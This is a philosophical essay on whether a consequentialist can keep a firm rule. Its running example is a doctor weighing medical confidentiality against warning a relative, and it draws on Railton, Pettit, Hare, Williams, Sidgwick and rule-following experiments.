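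The problem with "follow me unless" arises here too. She may have written "never tell" in her diary without exception, but if she will break the rule whenever the balance favours telling, it has the same effect as the rule the council rejected. She knows she will do this, so she gains little from the stricter wording.

Her earlier self has less claim to authority than a council would. She knew no more medicine on that Sunday than she does now, though she was calm, had no patient in front of her, and was thinking about her whole career. Her later self remembers what she thought then and also knows about Steve and Kate. Sherwin argues that the general belief that keeping the rule does more good over time still stands, but the new evidence supports a better belief, that she will do best by keeping the rule except in the case before her.

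The remedies also change when the same person makes and follows the rule. If the doctor would later forgive herself for telling Kate, she already knows that when she picks up the telephone. To keep the rule she follows separate from the rule by which she judges her breaches, she needs another person. She could resolve to tell a secret only if an ethics committee agreed. This would still be a binding rule, since she would follow the committee's answer and not her own. It helps with temptation, because the committee is not sitting opposite the crying wife, and it will catch some mistaken exceptions. But if the committee wrongly refuses in Kate's case, the doctor again has a rule that was right to make and is right to break.

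Self-deception works only if the doctor forgets that she is deceiving herself. Sherwin retells W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who stifled his doubts about an old ship until he believed it was safe. He sent it to sea full of passengers, and it sank. The doctor would have to stifle what she knows about Kate in a similar way. A less dishonest version relies on her not thinking of such facts in the first place. Schauer writes, in a passage quoted in Alces's *The Unruliness of Rules* (2003), that entrenchment makes the features a rule ignores "less subject to recall on demand". After twenty years of strict secrecy, a doctor might never ask who else could have Steve's disease, but this doctor has already asked.

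Automatic punishment holds up best. Suppose the doctor gives a friend £5,000, with instructions to send it to a cause she detests if she ever tells a secret. She will lose the money whether or not she remembers why she made the arrangement. She needs the friend because she would probably let herself off if she had to fine herself. The threat may well keep her silent for the ten minutes in which the crying wife makes telling seem best. But the fine is the same whether telling is a mistake or, as in Kate's case, really is better. If the fine is small, a benevolent doctor will pay it and telephone Kate. If it is large enough to stop her, Kate will go without screening. Silence may even then have the better results, but only because telling would send money to a cause that would put it to bad use.

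Schauer proposes a remedy that a person can apply alone. If she knows that she underestimates how much one breach encourages the next, she could give her rule a fixed weight in advance. She would then use that weight even when the reasons for it seemed not to apply, for example when nobody could find out about the breach. He is right that she would sometimes act differently from a rule-sensitive particularist, and she would often do better when making an exception would be a mistake. He admits that some people may find this psychologically implausible in one person, and thinks it more plausible when somebody else imposes the weight. When the case arises, she can always ask why she should use a weight that she knows is wrong for it.

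### Whether an exclusionary reason binds someone who knows the answer

The doctor might treat her Sunday resolution as Ann treats her tiredness, as a reason not to act on her own opinion about Kate. Raz's definition allows this even after she has formed the opinion. An exclusionary reason applies to what she acts on, so she can believe that telling would be better and still have a reason not to act on that belief.

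Whether she has such a reason depends on Raz's condition. Under temptation she does, because her calm judgement is better than the one she makes while the wife is crying, and following her earlier self makes her conform better to her own reasons. The same is true in a mistaken exception, as long as her rule is more reliable than her opinion. In a true exception, she knows that following the rule would make her conform worse, so she has no such reason.

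Raz does not think people may disobey an authority whenever it makes a mistake, because they would then have to check everything it did. According to Almeida Ribeiro, he makes an exception for clear mistakes, but it is hard to say what makes a mistake clear. Raz uses a column of about thirty numbers to show that a clear mistake need not be a large one. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though perhaps by less than 1. Another total might be wrong by thousands, and nobody would notice without adding up the column again.

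The doctor found her exception by weighing everything again: Steve's likely reaction, her other patients and the effect on herself. By Raz's test, the mistake in her rule may therefore be large without being clear, and she should keep the secret. But one purpose of the test is to spare people the work of checking, which she has already done. The other is to protect them from their own errors. This purpose still applies if she only thinks she knows the answer, but not if a colleague has checked her reasoning, the medical facts are certain and she really does know.

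She could reply that she should follow her rule as a whole, because following it for every secret does better than judging each one for herself. But a rule that covered every secret except those where she knows the answer would do better still. The council couldn't use such a rule, because doctors who know and doctors who merely feel sure would both claim the exception. For the same reason, the doctor couldn't rely on it on that Sunday. Once she knows the answer in Kate's case, that reason no longer applies, and she can't justify excluding her own judgement. If she wants her rule to hold even in a true exception, she has to do something before she works out what would be best for Kate.

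## Choosing not to calculate

The doctor's simplest option is to decide beforehand to keep every secret without calculating what would follow from telling it. If people who don't calculate do more good than people who do, she has a consequentialist reason not to.

The usual reasons for not calculating, such as lack of time and the effort it takes, don't help the doctor much, because once Steve has told her his diagnosis she immediately sees what it means for Kate. Railton gives more promising examples. A timid employee knows that if he stops to consider whether to ask for a raise, he will lose his nerve. A man who keeps wondering how to behave at parties behaves awkwardly, and a tightrope walker does better not to think about the value of concentrating. Even if these people could calculate instantly and without mistakes, calculating would still spoil what they were trying to do.

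### Benefits that calculation destroys

In *Restrictive Consequentialism* (1986), the philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Geoffrey Brennan distinguished two ways in which calculation can destroy a benefit. A benefit is *calculatively elusive* if people lose it when they calculate the results of each act. It is *calculatively vulnerable* if they lose it even when they act from habit or feeling and use calculation only to watch the results and step in when the habit would do harm.

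The tightrope walker's balance is elusive but probably not vulnerable. He can keep his mind on his feet and still climb down if he feels the rope fraying. The man at the party may be worse off, because even occasionally checking whether he seems natural could make him stiff again.

The difference matters because giving up control has a drawback. Suppose a disposition benefits someone by 1,000 points over her lifetime, and she would gain another 200 by spotting the exceptional cases and acting on them. The table shows her total under three policies, ignoring the time she spends calculating.

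| The benefit is | She calculates every act | She only supervises | She gives up control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither elusive nor vulnerable | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Elusive but not vulnerable | 200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Elusive and vulnerable | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |

Giving up control loses her the 200 points in every row, and she gets something in return only in the last row. If the benefit is elusive but not vulnerable, she should act from habit and go on supervising. A benefit can also be partly vulnerable. With these figures, she should give up control only if supervising would destroy more than a fifth of the benefit. The loss also depends on how well she judges exceptions, and someone who misjudges them badly enough would lose nothing by giving up control.

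The doctor benefits from patients speaking freely. They would speak less freely if they knew that she supervised her own discretion and might one day decide against them. But they see only what she does and says, and *t*, the loss of trust, already includes the damage from an actual breach. Supervision does more harm if she is honest, because she can't simply say no when a patient asks, "Would you ever tell anyone?" She has to add a condition, which a doctor who has given up control doesn't need. So supervision can reduce patients' frankness somewhat, but probably less than it reduces the ease of the man at the party.

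Giving up control may also be impossible. People do give it up when they acquire a disposition they can't suspend at will, so they have to do their calculating beforehand. A father, for example, can't stop loving his son for an afternoon, even if that would make him a fairer referee at the school match. But a person can drop a diet at any meal, and the doctor can pick up the telephone whenever she likes. She can't give up control once and for all, so she has to keep declining to use it, and in a true exception she needs a reason to decline. The benefits of being a doctor who never calculates aren't such a reason, because she has already counted whatever part of them the call would destroy.

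### The sophisticated consequentialist

Railton describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional tells him to think less about his performance and more about the game, and he gradually comes to love tennis for its own sake. He plays better, and if he hadn't, he would have given up the new approach. He can admit to himself that he still wants to win.

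The sophisticated consequentialist's motives have a similar structure. She wants the best results, but she also does many things for their own sake or for other people's. She is a consequentialist because she meets a *counterfactual condition*. She need not act for the sake of the best results, but she would live differently if her way of life did not serve them.

Two husbands illustrate the contrast. John explains his devotion to Anne by saying that people should help where they are well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might reasonably be hurt by this. Juan explains his devotion to Linda by saying that he loves her. It takes a friend's question about needier people for him to add that the world is better with close relationships in it, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was worst off. Juan doesn't visit his wife in order to improve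 the world, though he would try to change his life if he came to think it morally indefensible.

One might doubt whether Juan can care about Linda for her own sake if his commitment to her is conditional. Railton replies that this confuses the strength of a commitment with its structure. A man can be devoted to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, even though only one can come first when their needs conflict.

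### Juan buys the ticket

In Railton's example, Juan and Linda are married but work in different places and usually meet every other week. One week she seems low, and he considers making an extra trip. He could instead give the fare to Oxfam to help build a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the donation would do more good, even after allowing for Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this and could stay at home and donate the money if he tried, but he makes the trip anyway.

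Railton thinks the act is wrong even though the character behind it may be right. Suppose that Juan does 1,000 points of good in his life, and that on six occasions he visits Linda when a donation would have done 10 points more. A less devoted Juan would make all six donations and gain 60 points, but he would also grow cynical and self-centred and do 200 points less good elsewhere, ending up with 860. A man who was just as devoted but stayed at home and donated on only those six occasions would do 1,060 points of good. If Juan can't become that man, the best character he can have will sometimes lead him to do what he knows he ought not to do.

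Railton calls the visit wrong only in the sense that Juan had a better act available. He doesn't mean that the visit had no merit or that anyone should blame Juan. He also suspects that people who feel the visit must be right are reacting to the thought of a husband so righteous that he would stay home and write a cheque while his wife is miserable.

The two verdicts are consistent, just as a medical council can be right to make a rule that a doctor is right to break. But Juan has to decide what to do, and the value of his character gives him no reason to travel, because in Railton's example staying at home once would not change that character. Juan could send the money and still be a devoted husband next week. His reason for going is that Linda is unhappy and he loves her. The value of his character explains why it may be good that he won't try to stay at home.

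Juan's case shows that a person can knowingly do less good without being confused or weak-willed, and that a consequentialist can approve of his being that sort of person. But Juan can do this because he cares about something besides results. The doctor has no such reason for staying silent, because her rule is justified by its results. If her discretion does more good than any other character she could have, that gives her a reason to be discreet in general, but she can telephone Kate and still be a discreet person.

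### Keeping watch without looking

The counterfactual condition also creates a difficulty for Juan. If his way of life stopped doing good and he never noticed, he wouldn't change it, so he wouldn't meet the condition. To meet it, he has to monitor his life somehow, but monitoring destroys a vulnerable benefit. If married love is vulnerable, Juan can't both preserve it and remain a sophisticated consequentialist.

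Railton accepts that people will meet the condition only imperfectly, and that it might lead someone to abandon consequentialism altogether. If a demon punished mankind for failing to follow Kant's ethics, consequentialists would have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase their old theory from human memory. Railton thinks this would not make consequentialism false. It would, however, end the monitoring, and if the demon later died, the converts would recognise no reason to change back.

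Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, suggests a less drastic solution. A guard who has to keep people from using a door can read a book all day, provided that anyone who tries to enter will make a noise and that he is ready to get up when he hears it. Pettit calls this *virtual control*. Similarly, a good friend who is asked to help move an apartment agrees without weighing the consequences. If the request is to help move a body, a warning light should come on, and the friend should start to think. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (2024), Pettit adds that a person on standby doesn't have to keep checking that no light is on. This is his answer to Bernard Williams's complaint that such a friend has "one thought too many".

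This seems right about friendship. Few people would feel less loved on learning that a friend would hesitate over a corpse. If so, friendship can survive some kinds of supervision, and whether it is vulnerable depends on how easily the warning light comes on. If the light responded to every better use of Juan's money, it would always be on, because some village always needs a well. But if it responded only to corpses, he would miss many chances to do far more good elsewhere. It is hard to decide how sensitive the light should be. *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* addresses this question by discussing when an agent should leave her indirect methods and go back to deciding directly by results.

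Virtual control is a poor way for the doctor to keep her rule. Kate's case should set off almost any warning light. The doctor then calculates, finds that telling would do more good, and telephones. For a consequentialist, virtual control has worked as it should, but the doctor is no longer keeping the rule. A patient's wife crying in the surgery, or a case the doctor has misread, may set off the same light. Virtual control spares her from calculating on ordinary days, but it doesn't protect her from temptation or from making a mistaken exception once the light is on.

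### Reviewing a character once a year

A person can also review the whole policy at intervals. The doctor could set aside one Sunday each January to consider whether strict secrecy was still doing good, and refuse to consider it on any other day. This would satisfy the counterfactual condition, with a delay of up to a year, because she would change her policy if the evidence turned against it. The tennis player probably does something similar. He can judge his new approach by a season's results without judging it during a rally.

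An annual review deals well with temptation, because by January the ten minutes when telling the crying wife seemed best are long over. It also gives the doctor some protection against mistaken exceptions, because she can look at a year's cases together and compare her first impressions with what happened later.

Kate's case is more awkward. Suppose Steve tells the doctor about his disease in March. If the doctor waits until her January review, Kate loses ten months in which she could have had a test. At the review, the doctor will probably see that her policy needs an exception for relatives at risk of a treatable disease, and she can then make the call under a better rule. But if Kate's circumstances were so unusual that no rule worth learning would cover them, the review would confirm the old policy, even though breaking it for her would still do more good.

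The doctor could also hold the review in March, before its scheduled date. If she already knows what it would conclude about Kate, she has good reason to do so, because she has already thought about the case and the schedule works best when she hasn't.

### What the condition does to a friendship

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the alienation comes from the conditions that govern a relationship, rather than from monitoring that intrudes on people's thoughts, which has been the worry so far. On their view, these conditions help to make the relationship the kind it is. Railton removes consequentialism from Juan's motives but keeps it in the disposition that governs them, and Cocking and Oakley think this disposition itself alienates Juan from his wife.

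Two colleagues might have lunch together every week and enjoy each other's company, even though one of them would stop coming if the other were no longer useful to her career. She never thinks about this at lunch, and he may always be useful. If he found out, he would still be right to feel that they had not been friends in the way he thought.

*The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, by Baker and Maguire, adds detail about what a friend can reasonably want. It isn't enough for a consequentialist to have "this will help Joe" among her motives, or even to be more strongly motivated to help her friend Joe than a stranger. She might favour Joe only because she is surer that her help will work for him, and would help the stranger instead as soon as the evidence slightly favoured doing so. Joe may hope that his interests count for more across a suitable range of circumstances, and that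 they do so because he is her friend.

Railton replies that an objector must show that this particular condition would destroy the relationship. Most commitments are conditional, and people often value a partner partly for having moral limits. This is a good answer when the limit is refusing to help with a crime, but a weaker one when the limit is that somebody else would benefit more from the time, which is no fault of Linda's.

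A consequentialist can go further and argue that if being ready to leave whenever a marriage is not the best available option would spoil the marriage, Juan has a consequentialist reason not to be ready to leave. The counterfactual condition could apply to his loving character as a whole. He would then never leave Linda, even if the fare could do more good elsewhere, but he would try to change his character if it turned out to do more harm than good. Linda may still find it odd that, given enough evidence, Juan would try to stop caring for her.

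The objection has less force against the doctor than against Juan. Patients want her to keep their secrets, and most can accept that she does so for the sake of public health. They mind about the condition mainly because it affects which secrets she will tell. But this also weakens her case for not calculating, because she gains less by giving up supervision if it does less to spoil the benefits of secrecy.

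### Counting the disposition among the results

Pettit argues that in cases like Juan's, most consequentialists count only what he calls situation-dependent consequences, such as the relief that a repaid loan brings. He would also count disposition-dependent consequences, which an act has because of the attitude behind it.

Suppose you are new in town and a colleague helps you move into your apartment. Your boxes get moved whatever his motive. But an opportunist would have stayed at home if you had been of no use to him, whereas a friend would have come even in the rain and in a bad mood. Pettit says the friend helps *robustly*, meaning that he would have helped in a wide range of circumstances. He counts robust help as a good beyond the help itself, since you can rely on it, and he thinks you enjoy it even if you discover the friendship only later. Friendship, respect and fidelity to promises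 are goods of this kind. People can give them only by acting from the right disposition, so someone who helps a friend after calculating that friendship promotes the general good has not given friendship in that act.

This would explain why a consequentialist should often not calculate, and it might also reverse Railton's verdict on Juan. In the figures above, the donation does 10 points more good than the visit. If the love that Juan shows by visiting is worth another 15, the visit is the best act. The donation gets no comparable addition, because Juan can give the villagers a well but not love.

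But if the donation would instead do 30 points more good than the visit, it is again the better act by 15 points, and Juan again has to choose between the best act and the one his love prompts. Railton stipulated that the donation was better overall. A new consequence means that fewer cases fit this description, but the conflict remains in those that do. The new consequence may also be small. Pettit says robust help matters because people can rely on it, and if Juan's character stays the same, Linda can rely on him about as much whether or not he comes this weekend.

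For the doctor, the new item is the fidelity that Steve receives when she keeps his secret. Write its value as *r*, separately from *g*, *t* and *d*. Breaking the rule is then better, all effects counted, only if

*g* > *t* + *d* + *r*.

In discussing the desert-island promise, Smart counts only *t* and *d*, and leaves out *r*. If Pettit is right, fidelity is worth something even to a man who never learns whether his secret was safe, and some cases that look like true exceptions are really mistaken ones. Kate's case could be one of them, though *r* would have to be very large to outweigh her risk of cancer.

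The doctor also faces a problem about her reasons. Pettit holds that giving someone fidelity means keeping a promise because one made it. She keeps Steve's secret because secrecy has good results, so her silence doesn't give him fidelity, and she can't add *r* to the reasons for staying silent. She can't produce *r* by staying silent for its sake either, since that would also be the wrong reason. Pettit thinks a person can choose to treat as reasons the things that would matter to someone faithful, and can cultivate that disposition over time. The doctor could therefore try to become someone to whom "I gave him my word" matters directly, and she would have good consequentialist grounds to try. If she succeeded, good results would no longer be her only reason for keeping the rule.

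## Valuing the rule for its own sake, and what reflection does to that

If the doctor came to care about secrecy itself, the thought of telling would repel her, much as most people recoil from reading a friend's diary even when nobody would find out. John Stuart Mill wanted people to feel this way about virtue in general. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he compared virtue with money. People first want money for what it will buy, but many come to want it for itself, and a miser would rather have it than spend it. Similarly, someone who first values virtue as a means to happiness can come to love it as part of her happiness. Mill thought this much better than miserliness, since misers often harm other people and lovers of virtue help them.

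He applied this even to cases in which a virtuous act lacks its usual good results. He wrote that a person's mind is not in the state that does most for the general happiness unless she loves virtue "as a thing desirable in itself". He thought people needed to be able to rely on their own and each other's conduct, and that they could do so only once the will to act rightly had become a habit.

The doctor could love secrecy for its own sake, as Mill describes, and still believe, and tell any student who asked, that only its results justify it. The trouble would start when she asked herself what justifies it with Kate in mind.

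### Archangels and proles

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, tried to explain how someone can be deeply attached to a principle and also know what it is for. His fullest account is *Moral Thinking* (1981), but the main ideas already appear in his 1978 lecture *Moral Conflicts*. He distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people act on and feel real attachment to fairly simple principles, such as "keep your promises". These have to be simple because people must learn them and apply them to situations that are never quite alike. Hare asks his audience to imagine driving a car without having learned how, and deciding afresh at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

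At the critical level, people choose which principles to live by and settle conflicts between them. A critical thinker looks for a judgement that she could accept no matter which of the affected people she was. Hare argues that she will reach the same judgements as an act utilitarian. She can consider any detail of the case, since nobody has to memorise her conclusion.

Hare imagines two characters who each use only one level of thinking. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. He immediately understands a new situation, including the results of every possible act, so he needs no habits or principles. The prole, named after the working class in George Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically even when he has time, so he has to get his principles from other people. Everyone resembles both characters to some extent.

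Hare thinks the best intuitive principles are those whose acceptance would bring people's conduct closest to the archangel's. These may differ from the principles that would do the most good if people followed them perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains this as a difference between a principle's observance utility, the good that comes of acting on it, and its acceptance utility, roughly the good that comes of intending to act on it. A principle that allowed adultery when a marriage was already breaking up might have a higher observance utility than a simple ban but a lower acceptance utility, because would-be adulterers would persuade themselves that every marriage they wanted to interfere with was breaking up.

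Hare compares choosing a principle to deciding whether to wear a seat belt. Suppose belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5%, such as when the car catches fire. A driver who wants to avoid injury should make a rule of wearing one. This is a good argument for learning a firm rule of secrecy, but, like Smart's 99% figure, it no longer applies once the doctor knows how Kate's case will turn out.

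### When to think critically

According to Hare, people need critical thinking when their principles conflict. The doctor has presumably learned both to warn people of serious danger and to keep secrets, and she can't do both for Kate and Steve. Hare adds that even when principles don't conflict, a person can always ask whether an old principle suits a new situation, and that it is "mere intellectual sloth" to pretend otherwise.

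Like Smart, Hare warns of haste and bias, since people easily "cook" their critical thinking to suit themselves. So how much a person should think like an archangel depends on how closely she resembles one. He says there is "no philosophical answer" about when to think this way, and that people have to know themselves.

That advice is sensible when the doctor has a quiet evening to consider whether she is calm and has the facts about Kate. It is less useful while the unfaithful husband's wife is crying in the surgery. Two principles conflict there too, because the doctor has learned to relieve distress, so she seems to have the same licence to think critically. To refuse it, she would have to notice that pressure was distorting her judgement, which is hard to do under pressure. She may also make a mistaken exception while calm, because she overrates her powers.

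If she does think critically about Kate, and does it well, she will conclude that she should make the call, and Hare would want her to act on that conclusion. His intuitive principles are not binding rules, because they are *overridable*, meaning that a person can still hold one while deciding not to follow it in a particular case. But he also refuses to call them rules of thumb. An engineer can depart from a rule of thumb without a qualm, whereas a decent person feels compunction when she breaks a promise or tells a lie, even if she is right to do it. Hare notes that lie detectors depend on this reaction, and says he is glad to have it.

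### Williams on seeing a disposition as a device

Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, doubted that anyone could hold a principle with this kind of feeling and also regard it as a means to good results. Suppose a doctor values secrecy for its own sake. When the wife cries, this doctor hardly considers telling, because she sees it as a betrayal of a man who trusted her. She doesn't treat her inclination to stay silent as one reason to weigh among others. If she saw her sense of betrayal as a mechanism that usually led to good results, she would naturally wonder whether it was doing so now, and would then be making the calculation that her attachment was supposed to spare her.

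When she thinks critically, however, only results count, and she has to see her horror at betraying Steve as a useful mechanism that happens not to suit Kate's case. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Williams says that moral responses are "a way of seeing the situation". He thinks a person can't combine this with the archangel's view, in which her dispositions are only a means to good results.

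Learning to switch faster between the two levels would not help her. Steve's having trusted her matters in itself at the intuitive level, but only for its consequences at the critical level. She has one decision to make, and she can't follow both views if they disagree about what to do.

One defence is that the two kinds of thinking happen at different times, so a person is never vividly aware of both at once. *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994), which discusses the dispute between Hare and Williams, calls this "a sort of mystification", even if it can be made to work. The criticism seems too harsh for ordinary days. A doctor who thought about the purpose of secrecy on Sunday need not think about it on Monday, and she is not hiding it from herself if she could recall it without embarrassment. But in Kate's case the doctor is doing both kinds of thinking at once, because she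 can see that her principle fails to serve its purpose while she is deciding what to do.

### Compunction after the decision

Hare had anticipated the objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied in *Moral Thinking* that a commander in battle can think at once about tactical details, the overall aim of victory and the principles he learned in training, such as economy of force. That is true of commanders, but it doesn't answer Williams, because a commander who sees that economy of force would lose him the battle abandons it and has nothing to feel guilty about. He was using the principle as a rule of thumb, which the encyclopedia calls "a paper shield against temptation".

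Hare's own examples of compunction are a better reply. In one, Hare is smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. He is certain that he ought to lie to the border guards, but he still feels guilty when he does. He also discusses a film, *The Cruel Sea*, in which a naval commander can stop an enemy submarine only by dropping depth charges among shipwrecked sailors, and does so in anguish. These reactions are believable, and they count against the claim that nobody can combine the two ways of seeing, because they show how a person can be convinced that a lie is right and still see it as a rotten thing to have to do.

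In both examples, though, the person breaks the principle. Hare does the same in a milder example, where he cancels a picnic he has promised his children in order to show an old friend round Oxford. His feelings remain after critical thinking, but he does not act on them. A doctor like him would telephone Kate and feel awful about it. This fits Hare's view, since he wants people to override their principles in such cases, but his theory does not explain how love of a rule could keep the doctor silent.

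Perhaps the feeling only needs to be stronger. Suppose that telling the crying wife seems to the doctor better by 10 points while the pressure lasts, and that telling Kate really is better by 200. An aversion worth 25 points will stop her from telling the wife but not from calling Kate, as she should want. An aversion worth 300 will stop both. The aversion works like the fixed weight that Schauer suggested giving to a rule, except that she feels it without deciding to apply it, so it is harder to argue away. It has the same defect, because whether it stops her depends on how large the gain seems, not on whether she has judged the gain correctly. If she wrongly believes that some other breach would gain 200 points, an aversion of 25 will not stop her.

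If the doctor's aversion were 300, she would resemble Railton's Juan, whose devotion to his wife leads him knowingly to do less good than he could. Henry Sidgwick thought a utilitarian had to condemn anyone who did this, but Railton disagrees. If the doctor can't have a strong aversion to gossip without an equally strong aversion to warning Kate, she may do more good over her life by keeping both. She would still know that failing to warn Kate was wrong by her own standard.

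### Attachments that survive knowing where they came from

Whether she could stay attached to secrecy after such a thought is partly a psychological question. People keep many attachments after learning what caused them. A mother who reads that evolution shaped her love for her baby does not love the baby less. Someone who was sick after eating oysters may find them disgusting for years, even if she knows that a virus made her sick and the oysters were fine. Railton's tennis player knows that he learned to love the game in order to win, and he still loves it.

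Other attachments are more fragile. A man who keeps a custom because he believes God commanded it may give it up when he learns that a shopkeeper invented it to sell candles. His attachment depended on a false belief about where the custom came from. The doctor can't make this kind of discovery, because she has always known why doctors keep secrets.

The doctor faces a different danger because she wants good results. When she sees that her attachment to secrecy is about to produce a bad one, she judges the attachment by her own aim. The mother does not face this danger, because she has no wish to spread her genes, and learning that her love helps to spread them gives her no standard for criticising it. The doctor is closer to the person who dislikes oysters. He still feels disgust, but he thinks it is a nuisance, and he would try to eat oysters if they were the only food on the island.

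Chappell (2023), in *The Alienation Objection*, makes a related distinction between people and hobbies. In his view, utilitarians can care directly about a friend, because overall well-being matters only because each individual matters. A hobby, however, is valuable at most as a means to things like happiness and company. Chappell thinks that dwelling on this could spoil the hobby, just as dwelling on the importance of sleep is bad for an insomniac. He regards this as a practical problem that people can solve by thinking about something else, because seeing a hobby as merely useful is not a deep moral mistake.

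The doctor's rule seems more like a hobby than a friend. She can care about both Steve and Kate for their own sakes, but then her concern for them gives her reasons both to keep the secret and to break it. To be repelled by a breach whatever happened to either of them, she would have to care about secrecy apart from the people it protects. This looks much like the attitude that Smart, in Smart and Williams, calls superstitious. She also can't solve her problem by thinking about something else, as the insomniac can, because she is trying to decide what to do about Kate.

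Chappell also describes a worry about anyone who does manage to value the rule for its own sake. The philosopher Michael Stocker used the term "moral schizophrenia" for a split between the reasons a person accepts in theory and the motives she acts on. A doctor has this split if she keeps silent out of love for secrecy but believes that only results could justify her silence. Usually the split does no harm, because her motive and her theory lead to the same act. In Kate's case they lead to different acts, and each time the doctor asks herself why she is silent, her honest answer gives her a reason to speak.

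### Keeping the justification from other people

If reflection weakens an attachment because the person knows its purpose, she might do better not to know it. A theory is *self-effacing* if, by its own standard, people should not believe it or should not use it. Baker and Maguire note that self-effacement is a matter of degree. A theory might recommend that people seldom think about it, that only a few believe it, or that everyone forget it.

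Sidgwick considered the second possibility in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that on utilitarian principles it may be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another, and right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. A breach that nobody hears about sets no example. He concluded that utilitarians should want most people to reject the idea that secrecy can make an act right, and that this conclusion should also stay comparatively secret, although he published it in a book that went through several editions.

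Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind an elite who know the real justification for a society's rules and manage everyone else through simpler beliefs. The people they manage can't object to the justification, because they don't know what it is. The elite may also be wrong, or may reason their way to the conclusions they want, as other people do, and secrecy makes it harder for anyone to correct them.

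Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They accept that consequentialism sometimes makes it right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do or recommend in public. They argue that this helps explain how a person can accept consequentialism and still disapprove of some acts it makes right, much as Smart would have people condemn the man who broke the desert-island promise. Williams's charge is also weaker against a single secret act than against a ruling elite, because the doctor would not be governing anybody if she could warn Kate without anyone finding out.

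But de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend secret exceptions, and the doctor wanted help in making none. What Sidgwick called esoteric morality might keep a rule firm among people who don't know its purpose, but he would let those who do know break the rule when they can do so safely. The doctor learned the purpose of secrecy long ago, so esoteric morality could keep her rule firm only if she forgot that purpose.

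### Forgetting the justification

Railton imagines a demon who punishes everyone who is not a Kantian. The demon gives people a reason to forget consequentialism without making it false. Railton points out that in other subjects philosophers generally distinguish whether a theory is true from whether people should accept it. For example, people might be better off not believing a true theory about how to build a bomb.

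Some philosophers reply that ethics is special because a moral theory must meet a publicity condition. Roughly, people must always be able to recognise the theory as true and teach it openly without thereby violating it. Railton answers that this begs the question against consequentialism, since it exempts adopting and teaching theories from being judged by their results. He also addresses the worry that a hidden theory might license some people to manipulate others. He replies that any way of making decisions could have this effect, since a different demon might increase manipulation whenever people followed Kant.

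Railton's argument defends the truth of consequentialism, but the doctor wants to know whether she would still follow her rule if she forgot its purpose. She probably would. If she sincerely believed that betraying a patient was wrong whatever the consequences, thinking about Kate would distress her but give her no reason to call. She would also keep the secret when she was tempted to tell it, or when she would otherwise have mistaken the case for an exception.

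She would also lose the ability to notice when the rule had stopped doing good. Suppose that a doctor who has forgotten the justification keeps secrets more firmly than a colleague who remembers it, and that this does 20 points of extra good a year. Then circumstances change. Perhaps patients begin to see doctors whether or not they trust them, because a new law requires regular examinations. Strict secrecy now does 30 points of harm a year. The colleague sees this and relaxes her rule, but the doctor does not. Over a career of thirty years:

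| The rule stops doing good after | Extra good before the change | Harm after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 200 | 600 | −400 |
| 18 years | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| 25 years | 500 | 150 | 350 |

With these invented figures, forgetting is worthwhile only if the rule keeps doing good for more than eighteen years. The doctor would have to predict this before she forgot, since afterwards she would have no reason to reconsider. If the rule was bad from the start, she would keep following it anyway.

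She could ask a friend to remember the justification for her and to tell her if it stopped applying. This differs from Government House because she has agreed to it. But the friend could influence her only if she were still willing to drop the rule on hearing that it did harm, and in that case she has not really forgotten what the rule is for. The friend would also have to decide whether to tell her about Kate if he learned of the case.

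People can't choose to forget why they follow a rule. A medical school could teach a new generation of doctors to think of confidentiality as sacred, but it would be too late for doctors who already see it as a means to good results.

### Waiting at a red light for nothing

People will keep a rule whose justification has been forgotten only if they can follow a rule without seeing any point in it. Experiments suggest that many can. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports a series of online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic task, a participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. She began with 20 units of money and lost one every second. She read in the instructions that she would earn most by moving as fast as possible, and also read, "The rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green". She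 was alone and anonymous, and breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody.

Among the 4,970 participants who started straight away, 70% waited, compared with 58% of the 2,762 who first had to answer questions about how waiting would affect their earnings. Participants who followed the rule gave up about half of what they could have earned. Gächter and colleagues then replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross, so that habits from real roads would not matter, and 60% still waited. A repeat in a university laboratory produced the same figure. Gächter and colleagues had adapted the task from a laboratory experiment by Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov, in which 62.5% of participants followed the rule.

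The tendency also seems fairly stable. Some participants did the traffic-light task alone three times in a row. Of those who had answered the questions about earnings, 50% waited the first time, 63% the second and 59% the third, so practice did not teach people to ignore the light. Gächter and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the rule was to put balls into a blue bucket, although a yellow one paid more. When the same people took part twice, a month apart, the average rate of rule-following was 61% the first time and 62% the second, and individuals tended to behave as they had before.

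These results count against the view that people drop a rule as soon as they see that breaking it would pay, but most participants did not follow the rule unconditionally. Gächter and colleagues asked a smaller group what they would do if various proportions of other people followed the rule, or disapproved of breaking it. Only about a fifth would wait in every case. Between 29% and 34% would never wait, and many of the rest would wait only if enough other people did, or if enough disapproved of jumping the light. In a second round of the task, 77% of people who were alone waited, compared with 55% of those who saw six others all jump the light. A follow-up by Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, again found that seeing violations leads to more of them. So a doctor may be able to keep to medical secrecy partly because her colleagues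 do, and she would have less support for a private rule that nobody else knew about.

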